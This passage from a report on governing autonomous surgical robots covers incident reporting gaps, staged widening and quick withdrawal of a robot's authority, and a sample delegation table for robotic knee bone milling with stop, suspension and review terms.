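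The reports required by American rules would omit much of what a committee needs to know. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions. If a robot aims a clip at the wrong duct and the surgeon stops it, the hospital may not have to report it, even though it is a valuable warning. Reports often leave out the software version, and a surgeon may not connect a leak that appears a week later with the robot.

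Guzman and colleagues propose stricter monitoring for surgical systems that can start irreversible actions by themselves. Manufacturers would have to take part in a registry, report monthly, and build in automatic shutdown triggers. The proposal is unfinished, since it gives the deadline for reporting a critical incident as "X hours". Gumbs and colleagues also support automatic suspension thresholds, and want every tool's autonomy to be open to revision after approval. Until regulators set such thresholds, a hospital has to choose its own and keep its own record of corrected errors.

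### Widening and withdrawing

A year of good results with the robot is evidence only about the patients and functions it was already authorized for. If a knee robot has worked well on mildly deformed knees, the committee still needs separate evidence before allowing it to operate on severely deformed ones. The committee should widen the robot's authority one change at a time. If it adds harder patients and removes an approval step in the same month, and complications then rise, it won't know which change to reverse.

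Withdrawing a robot's authority should be much quicker than granting or widening it. A surgeon who suspects a fault shouldn't have to wait for the next quarterly meeting, and if the suspicion was wrong, restoring the permission a week later does little harm. Patients already on the list can have the operation by hand, be referred elsewhere, or wait.

Hospitals may find it hard to withdraw an expensive robot's authority. Zhang and colleagues report that a surgical robot can cost more than $2 million to buy, and a department may have advertised it and arranged its schedule around it. It helps if the authority expires after a year, because the people who want to renew it then have to show that it is still justified.

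### A model delegation

This model covers bone milling in knee replacement and could fit on one page. The version numbers, limits and deadlines are examples. A hospital would have to set its own using the robot's labelling, the test results and its surgeons' record.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Procedure | First total knee replacement for arthritis |
| Robot and software | One named robot, with planning software 3.1 and control software 4.2 only |
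| Delegated steps | Milling the femur and milling the tibia |
| Functions | The robot proposes the plan and mills. The surgeon revises or approves the plan. Both monitor. The surgeon does everything else. |
| Operating envelope | Adults with sound bone, no infection and a deformity within the manufacturer's tested range; a CT scan less than six months old; conventional guides in the room |
| Supervisor | A named surgeon at the table, watching one robot and doing nothing else during milling. The surgeon has privileges for manual knee replacement and has passed a takeover drill and a test with planted planning errors in the past six months. |
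| Stop until the surgeon approves again | The bone has moved more than 1 mm since the last approval, a check point fails, or anyone wants a different cut |
| Stop and finish by hand | The bone has moved more than 3 mm, a check point fails twice, the cut would exceed 10 mm, or tracking doesn't return |
| Who may call a stop | Anyone in the room |
| Measures | Changes to plans, stops, takeovers and corrected errors in every case; serious complications within 30 days; knee function after one year |
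| Alarm | A score of 2.77, with 2% of patients having a serious complication as the acceptable rate and 4% as the unacceptable rate |
| Software updates | The manufacturer gives 30 days' notice. The delegation lapses until the committee has reviewed the changes and the new version has passed the local tests. The score restarts at zero. |
| Review | After the first 25 cases, then every three months. The delegation expires after 12 months unless the committee renews it. |
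| Widening | One new function or patient group at a time, with evidence for that change, new written terms and a second surgeon present for the first ten cases |
| Suspension | Any supervising surgeon or the medical director may suspend the delegation at once. It is suspended automatically after an alarm, an injury to a major artery or nerve, an unannounced software change or the loss of a case log. |
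| Restoration or withdrawal | The committee restores the delegation in writing once it knows the cause and has tested the remedy. If it can't do so within 90 days, it withdraws the delegation. |
| Signatures | The supervising surgeon, the head of engineering, and a committee chair who doesn't use the robot |
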